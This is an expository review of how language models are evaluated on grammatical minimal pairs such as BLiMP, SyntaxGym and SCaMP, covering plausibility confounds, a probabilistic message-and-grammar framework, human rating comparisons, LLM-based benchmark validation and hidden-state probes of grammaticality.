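Even if both sentences in a pair describe the same odd event, the oddity may not affect them equally. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) ask how anyone can rule out an interaction between the grammatical error and the implausible content. They cite Sprouse and colleagues' experiment with the words of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as evidence that implausibility may influence people even in a forced choice. But every string in that experiment used the same five words, so it did not compare implausible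 content with sensible content.

In Juzek and Häussler's ratings from 2019, an agreement error lowered scores only about half as much in sentences with a "for" clash. This supports the worry about interactions. It also suggests that the effect on BLiMP is limited, because BLiMP counts only which sentence scores higher, and the good sentence still does when the difference is halved. However, a subtle error that lowers the score of a sensible sentence by half a point could make no detectable difference in an absurd one.

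Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also criticise the templates for producing a thousand sentences with practically the same structure. For each BLiMP set, they wrote a simple rule based only on the order or presence of words, such as whether the verb agrees with the leftmost noun. The rules chose the right sentence in 84.35% of pairs on average, compared with 81.5% for GPT-2, and solved 14 sets perfectly. In Zorro, a similar benchmark with a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children, one set could be solved just by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is *the*.

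The researchers wrote these rules after looking at the tests, and a model trained on ordinary text can't see the tests in advance. The result therefore shows that a system could pass much of BLiMP without knowing how sentences are structured, but it doesn't show that any model passes this way.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the examples from *Linguistic Inquiry* and Adger's textbook that Sprouse and colleagues had used. This collection has 519 sentence types, with eight plausible wordings of each, and human ratings for every sentence. They arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs. All the models they tested were further from human performance on these pairs than on BLiMP, though the models were small by today's standards.

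Scores also depend on the choice of words. Across the eight wordings of the same structure, human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, while the steadiest neural model varied by 0.451 and most varied by more than 0.5. Since all the wordings were plausible, the models' extra variation probably reflects things like word frequency, which a single pair can't reveal.

However, plausible content doesn't guarantee a real contrast. The collection lists "Sarah counted the change accurately" as good and "Sarah accurately counted the change" as bad, but people rated both acceptable, with average z-scores of 1.23 and 1.21.

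### Designs that deal with plausibility openly

The makers of SyntaxGym, another set of tests for language models, wrote their items by hand. According to Hu and colleagues, they did so in a way that avoids implausible sentences. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) describes how the tests work. Instead of scoring whole sentences, researchers measure *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, at a chosen place:

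surprisal(word) = −log P(word | earlier words)

For each test, the researchers specified in advance which surprisals should be higher than others. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should assign higher surprisal to "is" than to "are". A test can require several such inequalities to hold. The researchers designed most tests so that a model limited to five words at a time would do no better than guessing.

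Measuring at one place in the sentence keeps odd words later on from affecting the result. Sensible content also reduces the chance that an absurd meaning will hide a grammatical difference. But a test with only sensible sentences can't show whether a model still follows the grammar when the content is strange.

SCaMP (Selectional Category Minimal Pairs) tests that. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) created it in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* to compare plausible and implausible sentences. Zorro's sentences are deliberately implausible, but Zorro also differs from BLiMP in many other ways, so they generated two new sets with identical structures and different words. In the implausible set, every sentence breaks a verb's selectional restriction, including the good member of each pair.

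They tested two small networks trained on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. One had first been trained on artificial languages. When items with repeated structures were excluded, that network scored 73.3% on plausible pairs and 72.1% on implausible ones, while the other scored 73.2% and 71.2%. Implausibility lowered the scores by only one or two points, whereas both networks fell about 27 points short of a perfect score even on the plausible pairs.

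*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* used SCaMP to find out what its probes had learned. The researchers trained the probes only on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones. A probe that responded to any oddity would have rejected all the implausible sentences, grammatical and ungrammatical, and its accuracy would have dropped to about 50%. Accuracy actually fell by an average of 1.06 percentage points across models, and by at most 4.34 for any one model.

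These results make it unlikely that odd content seriously distorts BLiMP's well-matched sets. They don't apply to the pair containing "The eye visited Irene", because only the bad sentence in that pair is odd.

### What a high BLiMP score shows

A high score on a well-matched set shows that a model favours the right form regardless of the event described. Plausibility can't produce such a score, so it is good evidence that the model has learned that particular contrast, and better evidence than a correlation with ratings. On sets that change a content word, the same score could come partly from what the model has learned about which events are likely.

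Even when the content matches, one set is rarely enough to show that a model knows a rule. In one BLiMP set, the right choice is "that", as in "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad", and the wrong one is "who". GPT-2 got 97% of these right. In another, the right choice is the question word, as in "Nina has learned who most men sound like", and the wrong one is "that". GPT-2 got 56% of these right, barely better than guessing. A general preference for "that" would produce this pattern, so the 97% doesn't show that GPT-2 knew when English needs each word. Warstadt and colleagues themselves advise against drawing conclusions from a single set.

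The overall score also depends on how researchers obtain the model's choice. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, tested models such as Llama-3 and Qwen2. Comparing raw sentence probabilities gave scores of 77% to 83%, no real improvement on GPT-2. They then asked a model whether each sentence in a pair was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". This raised the best score to 89.0%, and combining it with another method brought Qwen2 to 90.2%, above the human figure of 88.6%. Ide and colleagues describe that human figure as a majority vote, but it is the average for individual raters. The majority vote scored 96.4%, about six points above Qwen2.

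Newer models have closed that gap, at least on a sample. In 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna chose between the two sentences in each of 348 BLiMP pairs. At least two of the three models picked the intended sentence in 98.3% of the pairs, while a majority of human raters did so in 94.5%. The human figure is lower than the original 96.4% partly because it counts ties as failures. BLiMP has been public for years, so the models may have seen some of its pairs in training.

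At that level, a better score no longer means closer agreement with people, because a model can reach 100% only by preferring sentences that most people rejected.

### Language models as validators

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) used those three models to investigate what would happen if benchmark builders let a language model check their pairs. Builders might be tempted to do this because human validation is slow and costly.

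They used benchmarks for which every individual human answer is available. They had answers from about 20 people for each of 348 BLiMP pairs, and from 12 native speakers for each of 1,693 pairs from QFrBLiMP, a benchmark for Quebec French. They counted a pair as unsupported if at most half of the people chose the intended sentence, which was true of 19 English pairs and 112 French ones. An unsupported pair isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may speak different dialects or find the two sentences almost equally good.

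The three models checked every pair in two ways. In one, a model chose the more natural sentence and flagged the pair if its choice differed from the label. In the other, it rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5 and flagged the pair if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. Tang and Qu compared the models with panels of one, three and five people, using the remaining human raters as the standard. The table gives the results for BLiMP.

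| Validator | Agreement with the remaining raters' majority | Unsupported pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing | 95.3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing | 94.0% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna, choosing | 93.7% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 90.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rating | 82.7% | 52% |
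| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 81.2% | 38% |

When choosing, the models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but missed most of the unsupported pairs, which a validator is supposed to find. This is possible because so few labels are wrong. A validator that approved every pair would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time and find none of the unsupported ones. When rating, the models caught more unsupported pairs, but also flagged many that people clearly supported. English had only 19 unsupported pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

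Tang and Qu then asked whether the wrongly flagged pairs had anything in common. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and considered only pairs that most people supported. For each model they calculated

gap = accuracy on flagged pairs − accuracy on the other pairs

The researchers chose Gemini's ratings as the filter before testing the ten models, and with that filter the average gap was −18.9 points. The gap was negative for all 70 combinations of a model and a validator. Pairs flagged by one human judge were also harder than average, but by only 13.7 points.

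Deleting the flagged pairs makes the benchmark easier. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and a filter removes 20 pairs, of which the model got only 12 right. The same model now gets 68 of 80 right, so its score rises from 80% to 85%. In the actual study, filtering raised scores by 5.6 points on average, while removing the same number of pairs at random had no effect.

Using human answers to remove unsupported pairs also raises scores, because those pairs are hard for models too. But in French, the ten models scored 3.4 points higher on average after Gemini's filtering than after human filtering. Gemini removed 426 pairs, of which only 85 were unsupported. For the 348 English pairs, the two filters gave the same average score. Tang and Qu repeated the study in Dutch with the same filter and found a gap of −13.4 points, but again no difference between Gemini's filtering and human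 filtering. The ranking of the models hardly changed in English or French, so a filtered benchmark may still show which model is better while exaggerating how good they all are.

The likely explanation is that the validators and tested models learned from similar text. In one French pair, the intended sentence says that *copinages* (favours for friends) took up half the programme, and the other sentence uses the English loanword *plugs*. Ninety-two percent of the French speakers chose *copinages*. Six of the seven validators (three models with two methods each, plus their joint vote) flagged the pair, and eight of the ten tested models preferred *plugs*. Deleting this pair would hide a failure that the benchmark was meant to detect. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead. They didn't test whether plausibility, word frequency or something else causes the shared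 preferences.

In one of their English examples, plausibility does seem to have affected people's judgements. BLiMP labels "James is pleasant to flee from" as good and "James is apt to flee from" as bad, because the second leaves out whom James flees from. Only half of the raters chose the intended sentence. Tang and Qu suggest that people may use both versions, but hardly anyone would say the second one without naming someone. A simpler explanation is that it is easier to imagine a person who is apt to flee than one who is pleasant to flee from. None of the seven validators flagged the pair.

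## A 2025 analysis that separates message from grammar

The BLiMP paper defended its strange sentences only briefly, by arguing that both members of a pair are equally implausible. In 2025, Hu and colleagues worked out when that defence holds. They began with how a string of words gets written. Somebody puts a message into words, usually following the grammar but sometimes making a mistake. The string's probability therefore depends both on how often people want to express such a message and on whether the string is well formed.

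### Where a string's probability comes from

In symbols,

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every possible message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if the speaker makes an error. Each term is the probability of one route to the string s:

- P(m) is the probability that somebody wants to express message m.
- P(g | m) is the probability that they express it correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0).
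- P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is exactly the string s.

Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, so Hu and colleagues treat the choice between the two as part of the message. A string is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message, and ungrammatical if it can arise only through an error.

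Errors usually produce something close to the correct wording. In the error model, ε is the small chance of an error and K is the number of errors a speaker could make at that point. A particular error multiplies the probability by about ε/K, and two multiply it by about (ε/K)².

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with eight strings, made by choosing one word from each of {The, A} {moon, moons} {emerge, emerges}. Three of the strings are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Yet GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", probably because people talk about one moon far more often than about several.

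An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the probability of the message about the one moon is 10⁻⁹ and that of the message about several moons is 10⁻¹³. Let ε be 0.01 and K be 10, so each particular error makes a string 1,000 times less probable.

| String | Main route to it | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | one moon, no error | 10⁻⁹ |
| The moon emerge | one moon, one error | 10⁻¹² |
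| The moons emerge | several moons, no error | 10⁻¹³ |

The ungrammatical string is ten times as probable as "The moons emerge", even though speakers make errors only once in a hundred messages.

The same can happen with everyday sentences. "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because Cordelia is a rare name. A model that gives the first sentence a higher probability may still have learned how "herself" works.

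### Which pairs are fair

Hu and colleagues define a *meaning-matched pair* as the correct wording of a message and an ungrammatical string that is almost certainly a failed attempt at the same message. A *minimal pair* is a meaning-matched pair whose members are a single error apart. This is stricter than the usual sense, which only requires two sentences to differ in one grammatical respect. For example, "The moon emerges" forms a minimal pair with "The moon emerge", but not with "A moons emerge", which is several errors away.

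The paper's count of the moon pairs doesn't fit this definition. Hu and colleagues treat all 15 combinations of a grammatical and an ungrammatical string as meaning-matched, and seven of them as minimal pairs. But if an ungrammatical string is almost certainly an attempt at one of the three messages, it can't also be almost certainly an attempt at another. Each of the five ungrammatical strings can therefore match only one grammatical string, so at most five combinations can qualify.

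The difference matters because "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" are one error apart. If they counted as a minimal pair, GPT-2 would have failed a fair test. They don't count under the definition because, with the invented numbers, "The moon emerge" is 10,000 times more likely to come from the message about one moon than from the message about several.

In a true minimal pair, the message cancels out:

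log P(good) ≈ log P(m)

log P(bad) ≈ log P(m) + log(ε/K)

log P(good) − log P(bad) ≈ −log(ε/K)

These approximations also assume that errors are rare and about equally likely for every message. As a possible exception, Hu and colleagues mention that speakers may make errors more often when the correct wording of a message has several clauses nested inside one another.

The analysis also assumes that a good string is not too close to the wording of a much more common message. If the message about several moons had a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶, "The moons emerge" would arise more often from two errors in talking about the one moon (10⁻¹⁵). We could then infer little about the string's own message from its probability. Implausible sentences are the most likely to break this assumption, since many of them are one or two errors away from something people often say.

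Finally, the intended message must account for a similar share of the bad string's possible sources in every pair. If another common message could easily have produced the bad string, the string's probability rises and the difference within the pair shrinks, even though the error is the same.

### From probabilities to ratings

To apply the scheme to people, Hu and colleagues assume that a rating reflects how plausible the message is and how well the words convey it. They represent plausibility by the probability of the message and ill-formedness by the number of errors, d:

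acceptability ≈ w₁ log P(m) + w₂ d log(ε/K)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are how much each part counts in people's ratings. For a grammatical sentence d is zero, so only the first part remains. Subtracting the ungrammatical sentence's rating from the grammatical one's removes the first part and leaves −w₂ d log(ε/K), which depends on grammar alone. The analysis relies on Schütze's book for the claim that ratings reflect plausibility as well as form, but the book gives reason to suspect an effect of meaning without measuring one.

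The probability of a message is a poor measure of plausibility. "Cordelia went to the store" is as plausible as "He went to the store", but far fewer people have reason to say it. Adding "on Tuesday afternoon" makes the message even rarer. If the formula held for unrelated sentences, each added detail would make a sentence sound worse, but Lau, Clark and Lappin found only a weak relation between length and ratings. The problem doesn't affect comparisons within a pair, where the probability of the message cancels out, but it means the formula can't predict how people will rate sentences in general.

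Using the number of errors is also difficult because every minimal pair contains exactly one. If all errors were equally probable, the difference would be the same in every pair and there would be nothing to correlate. The prediction works only if some errors are more common than others, which Hu and colleagues allow, and if people mind the common ones less. That seems reasonable, since "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common slip, and participants in Langsford and colleagues' experiment rated such sentences well above most other ungrammatical types.

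### Does plausibility really cancel out?

If the formula for ratings is right, an odd message should lower the ratings of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences by the same number of points. But in the ratings Juzek and Häussler collected in 2019, nonsense lowered the ratings of grammatical sentences more than those of sentences with an agreement error.

This is more serious for some kinds of nonsense than for others. With the contradictions, the two drops differ by 0.51 points. The published test results imply a standard error of about 0.43 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The best-fitting version of the formula is off by only 0.13 points on each of the four averages. With the "for" clashes, the drops differ by 1.59 points, about four times the standard error, and the formula is off by 0.40 points on each average.

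The formula still fails if we count the "for" clash as a grammatical error. It adds up errors in the same way, so a second error should have as large an effect as it would alone.

A simple repair is to assume that people's ratings bunch together near the bottom of the scale. That would do little harm to a test like BLiMP, which depends only on which sentence in a pair is better. But Hu and colleagues' prediction about ratings concerns the *size* of the difference between the two sentences, which would then depend on plausibility. If the differences in people's ratings shrink for odd sentences and the differences in a model's scores don't, the correlation between them will be too low. If both shrink, some of the correlation will come from plausibility, even in perfectly matched pairs.

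Researchers could check this by having another group rate how plausible the good sentences are. If the difference between good and bad sentences gets smaller as plausibility falls, subtraction hasn't removed the effect of plausibility.

### Three predictions and their tests

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs. They used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and a version of GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 for Chinese.

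**The two sentences in a pair should have related probabilities.** If probability depended only on grammar, all ungrammatical strings would have about the same probability, close to zero. If it also depends on the message, both sentences in a pair should be fairly probable when they describe a common event and improbable when they describe a rare one. The two probabilities were strongly correlated in both English (BLiMP, SCaMP and SyntaxGym) and Chinese (two benchmarks).

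Hu and colleagues also expected weaker correlations in pairs whose messages were less similar. They measured similarity with a separate model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. They sorted the pairs into ten groups by this measure, and the correlation generally fell as the sentences became less similar.

These results rule out the idea that probability reflects grammar alone, but they give little support to the scheme itself. The sentences in a pair usually share nearly all their words and have about the same length, so a program that only multiplied word frequencies, with no information about grammar or messages, would also give them related probabilities. With this program, too, the relation would weaken as the sentences shared fewer words.

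**Differences in a model's scores should follow differences in people's ratings.** This is a harder test, because subtracting one sentence's score from the other's removes most of what the two sentences share. Hu and colleagues used 1,883 English pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. People had rated each sentence by itself on a 7-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to z-scores.

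The two sentences in some of these pairs had little in common. One pair matched a good sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". To remove such cases, Hu and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one string into the other, and dropped roughly the quarter of the pairs that needed the most.

In the pairs that remained, the models' differences correlated with people's in both languages. The correlation was stronger for closely matched pairs in English but not clearly so in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how closely they matched, that the model used to measure similarity may work less well for Chinese, or that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect slightly different factors. With only 213 pairs before filtering, this could also be due to chance.

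The filter counts edits and does not measure differences in meaning. It would keep the pair "Danielle visited Irene" and "The eye visited Irene", which are only a few edits apart but describe very different events. Plausibility could therefore still contribute to the English correlation. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the result is stronger for closely matched pairs, where plausibility can vary least.

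**Probability should separate unpaired sentences poorly.** To test this, Hu and colleagues pooled all the good and bad English sentences, including those in CoLA, and calculated the AUC, the chance that a random good sentence scores higher than a random bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

The 2025 analysis compared five scores: the raw log-probability, its average per word piece, SLOR and two other corrections. No AUC was above 0.75. SLOR and the average did best, so correcting for length helped somewhat. On the benchmarks of paired sentences, the same models gave the good sentence the higher score about 80% of the time.

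Under the scheme, a random good sentence g scores above a random bad sentence u roughly when

log P(m_g) − log P(m_u) > log(ε/K)

With the numbers from the moon example, a bad sentence gets a higher probability than a good one only if its message is more than 1,000 times as probable. That will happen often if messages vary enough in probability. Suppose a model gets every pair right, and the base-10 logarithms of the message probabilities follow a bell curve. The AUC is 0.98 if the curve's standard deviation is 1, 0.76 if it is 3, and 0.58 if it is 10. A model could therefore score perfectly on pairs and still have an AUC close to the one Hu and colleagues found.

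But we would also expect a low AUC from a model that had learned little grammar, so this result can't confirm the scheme. The scores on pairs, however, show that the models had learned something. Hu and colleagues find it odd that models which almost always write grammatical sentences give grammatical and ungrammatical ones such similar probabilities. They compare this with other cases in which a system can produce something that it can't reliably recognise.

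Hu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the pairs that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommended in place of BLiMP. Those pairs are not tightly controlled, so some of the models' mistakes on them may come from a difference in message between the two sentences.

### The objection that people don't need pairs

The method of comparing pairs has been in dispute since Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked 80 people and three OpenAI models whether the same sentences were grammatical. People were more accurate, while the models tended to say yes and often changed their answers when asked again. The two GPT-3 models were right 59% and 56% of the time.

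Another team, which included Hu and Levy, tested models on the same material by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences. According to Raphaël Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models had perfect or near-perfect scores on most constructions. The exception was centre-embedding, where people also did little better than chance.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this held models and people to different standards, because people judged sentences one at a time while models were given a comparison. In their view, a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, and people can tell without seeing a corrected version, so a model that needs one is unlike a person, however well it scores. They added that models may favour the good sentence simply because well-formed sentences are more common in their training text.

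They also argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For the two GPT-3 models, the best possible cut-off classified 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly. The researchers then tested 13 open models on BLiMP and their own sentences, and got accuracies between 55% and 61%.

Hu and colleagues reply that the cut-off test fails because a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. A grammatical sentence with a rare message can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a common message. Comparing the two sentences of a pair removes the effect of the message.

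They also argue that a comparison between people and models can be fair even if the two are given different tasks. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model has to know what "grammatical" means and be able to answer questions. A model that had never seen the word could fail even if it knew just as much about sentence structure.

This is a good answer to the argument about cut-offs, because it shows that a model could know the grammar and still fail that test. It doesn't show that a model can judge a sentence in isolation, as Leivada and colleagues say people do.

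Millière takes a middle position, arguing that even if a sentence is either grammatical or not, the strength of a preference within a pair can reveal degrees of knowledge, and that these degrees match people's judgements. This supports measuring preferences in pairs, but it does not show whether the model needs the pairs.

### How well people judge single sentences

The objection depends on people being good at judging sentences in isolation. *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs* (2020) tested this with 100 sentences drawn at random from *Linguistic Inquiry*. The original articles had marked 50 ungrammatical and left 50 unmarked, and most had no partner in the set. Juzek and Häussler had screened out ambiguous sentences, multiple centre-embeddings and other known sources of trouble. They told participants to ignore meaning and gave them the same two examples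 as in 2019.

The average ratings of 111 people put 20 of the 100 sentences on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the linguists' marks. Converting the ratings to z-scores reduced the number to 15. People, too, agree better with linguists when they compare sentences in pairs, as the 95% replication rate for pairs from the same journal shows. Juzek and Häussler explain that pairs hold other influences constant and so give a "purified" judgement.

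Individual raters separated marked from unmarked sentences less well than the averages did. The agreement figures imply that, leaving out the midpoint, about 64% of ratings of marked sentences fell in the lower part of the scale and 82% of ratings of unmarked sentences in the upper part. Treated as yes/no answers, these ratings have an AUC of 0.73, almost the same as the best AUC that Hu and colleagues found for models. The two AUCs come from different sentences, and using all seven points of the scale would probably raise the human one. Still, one person's ratings of single sentences evidently don't divide them as cleanly as Leivada and colleagues require a model's probabilities to.

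These disagreements aren't all mistakes by the raters. The linguists' marks may be wrong for some speakers, or may rest on an analysis that ordinary people have no reason to share. For obvious errors such as faulty agreement, though, any cut-off between 3 and 4 in the 2019 ratings would separate the averages for sentences with the error from those for grammatical sentences, whether or not the sentences made sense.

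That supports Leivada and colleagues on an important point. The errors in BLiMP are mostly clear, yet no cut-off on the 13 models' probabilities classified more than 61% of the sentences correctly. An odd message lowers people's ratings too little to hide a clear error, but the probability of a message can vary by many powers of ten, which is enough to hide one in a model's probabilities.

### Can a model judge a sentence alone?

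Besides measuring the probability a model gives a sentence, researchers can look for information about grammar in the model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates while processing the words. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made damaged copies of 50,000 English sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the end of each sentence.

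The probe was not trained on any of the standard benchmarks, but it distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical unpaired sentences in BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym better than the models' average log-probabilities did. It also worked in languages on which Wang and colleagues had not trained it. With Gemma-2-9B, the AUC for single Swedish sentences was 0.83 with the probe and 0.66 with probability, and for Russian it was 0.65 and 0.47. Because the probe scores one sentence at a time, its success can't depend on comparing a sentence with a better version.

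*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* reached a similar conclusion with 25 models, the smallest of which had only 14 million parameters. It used a very simple probe, which separately averages the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and uses the difference between the two averages to classify new sentences.

So models can contain information about the grammar of a single sentence even when their probabilities don't reveal it. A critic could object that the researchers used labelled examples to extract this information, so the model itself may not judge grammaticality. But experimenters also have to explain to people what "grammatical" means, as the early questionnaires showed.

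The most direct solution would be to ask a model to judge single sentences, as researchers do with people. Hu and colleagues wrote that asking systematically underestimates models' knowledge, but that is no longer true of the largest models. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), which tested how emphasis affects meaning, found that only sufficiently large models can handle direct questions. For those models, asking can be more reliable than comparing probabilities when the sentences are unlike the text a model usually produces.

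The three models that Tang and Qu used as validators could also rate BLiMP sentences one at a time, but their judgements matched people's more often when they chose between the two sentences of a pair. People, too, can judge a sentence alone but do better with a comparison.

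## Plausibility test sets as a check on a grammar measure

A probe that separates good sentences from damaged ones may be responding to strangeness of any kind rather than to grammar, since damaged sentences are also strange. Researchers can check this with a *negative control*, a test on material that lacks the property they want to measure. For a measure of grammar, they can use pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in plausibility, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The measure should do well on grammatical contrasts and no better than chance on these pairs.

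Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, use an analogy to explain why a control is needed. If too much salt is the only fault in any of the dishes, a diner's grimace looks like a reliable sign of salt, but it stops looking reliable once someone serves a dish with too much oregano. Similarly, a benchmark whose bad sentences are all ungrammatical can't show whether a measure detects ungrammaticality in particular or also responds to other faults.

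### Sentences about likely and unlikely events

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) brings together three sets of such pairs from earlier experiments. The table splits the largest set in two. The last two columns show how often the plausible sentence got the higher average rating from people and the higher probability from five language models.

| Plausible | Implausible | Pairs | Gap in people's ratings (share of scale) | People | Models |
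|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | 128 | 78% | 100% | 96% |
| The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | 129 | 38% | 95% | 78% |
| The actor won the award | The actor won the battle | 395 | 55% | 99% | 89% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal | The criminal is arresting the cop | 38 | 76% | 100% | 85% |

For most of the sentences, people rated how likely the event was to occur in the real world, on a scale from 1 to 7. For pairs like the one about the actor, they rated how typical the event was, and nobody asked them about grammar in either case. In the largest set, each sentence received about 23 ratings. The 100% for the laptop pairs is partly due to how raters were selected, because Kauf and colleagues dropped anyone who didn't rate the plausible sentences of this type at least a point higher than the implausible ones.

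The laptop pairs are also the least suitable as a control. "Buy" needs a buyer who can act, so "The laptop bought the teacher" breaks a selectional restriction, and anyone who treats such restrictions as part of syntax will expect a grammar measure to reject it. The other pairs mostly avoid this problem because they describe things that can happen, such as a boy tutoring a nanny, and break no rule of English.

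Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, made finer distinctions by giving the same phrase several endings. Fifty people rated how likely someone was to do each thing, from 0 to 100. Phrases like "baking a cake inside an oven" averaged 92.2. The average was 45.6 for endings like "an airfryer", 5.0 for those like "a freezer" and 4.2 for those like "a sigh". The airfryer type is the most useful for a control because it is unusual without being impossible or meaningless.

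### Probability fails the control

The models' percentages in the table are all well above 50%, so string probability responds to plausibility. Hu and colleagues would expect this, since a string's probability depends partly on how often people want to express its message. Some researchers recommend probability as a measure of plausibility. Kauf (2024) reports in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* that it works better than asking models directly.

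As with grammar, comparing scores works best within pairs, because word frequency and sentence length also strongly influenced the models' scores. The average scores for plausible and implausible sentences differed by only 19% of the range of scores among the laptop sentences, and by 6% among the nanny sentences.

Leivada and colleagues directly compared the effects of grammar and plausibility. They started from 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed each ending in four ways. "Cold beer" was merely less frequent, "water cold" was ungrammatical, "cold tears" was odd but possible, and "cold laptops" broke a selectional restriction. They measured how much each change raised the sentence's surprisal in eight models.

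In every model, endings like "cold laptops" raised surprisal more than ungrammatical endings like "water cold", by 2.3 to 4.7 units on average. Endings like "cold tears" raised it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and more in the eighth. A large rise in surprisal is therefore not enough to tell whether a sentence is ungrammatical or just strange.

However, the order of the effects depends on the examples. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also tested ungrammatical endings, such as "baking a cake inside grasp", and their neural models gave these lower probabilities than any of the grammatical endings. One likely reason for the difference is that "water" and "cold" both suit a glass and are only in the wrong order, while "grasp" is the wrong kind of word.

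These results do not undermine the use of probability to compare well-matched pairs. "Cold water" and "water cold" convey the same message, and all eight models gave the reversed order a lower probability. Leivada and colleagues' objection applies when researchers take a drop in probability to mean that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing that the message stayed the same.

Probability is an imperfect measure of plausibility too. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse than guessing in some conditions. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer", although of the two only an explorer could write one. Brakes are more closely related to cars, and this association may have affected the probabilities more than whether the event was possible. A good control set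 therefore has to match its sentences on how closely their words are related. Swapping the nanny and the boy does this automatically because it keeps the words the same.

### A probe that learned from damaged text

Wang and colleagues trained their probe on real sentences and on copies that were each damaged in one of three ways, so that it could learn about grammar without human judgements. The 50,000 real sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg, a collection of free books.

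| Damage | Original | Damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one to five random words | She bursts into tears and walks away. | She bursts into tears fringe and walks away. |
| Delete one to five words | They allowed this country to be credible. | They allowed to be credible. |
| Shuffle five neighbouring words | Have you been reading Spencer? | you reading Spencer Have been? |

The hidden state at the end of a sentence is a list of a few thousand numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is an original:

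P(original) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until originals score high and damaged copies score low.

Random damage doesn't always make a sentence ungrammatical. Deleting an adjective, for instance, often leaves a good sentence. Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check a sample of 5,000 damaged sentences, and report that 93.72% were ungrammatical. This was not a check against human opinion. The model also accepted 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the damaged copies. Those figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model had picked the better sentence from each pair. In that case the check would show only that the damaged copies were usually worse than the originals, not that they were ungrammatical.

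The next table compares the probe with average log-probability on the three English benchmarks, for the smallest of the six models and for the model with the weakest probe. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Llama-3.2-1B, probability | Llama-3.2-1B, probe | OLMo-3-7B, probability | OLMo-3-7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP pairs, accuracy | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80 |
| BLiMP single sentences, AUC | 0.61 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
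| CoLA, AUC | 0.67–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.50–0.55 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.55–0.60 |

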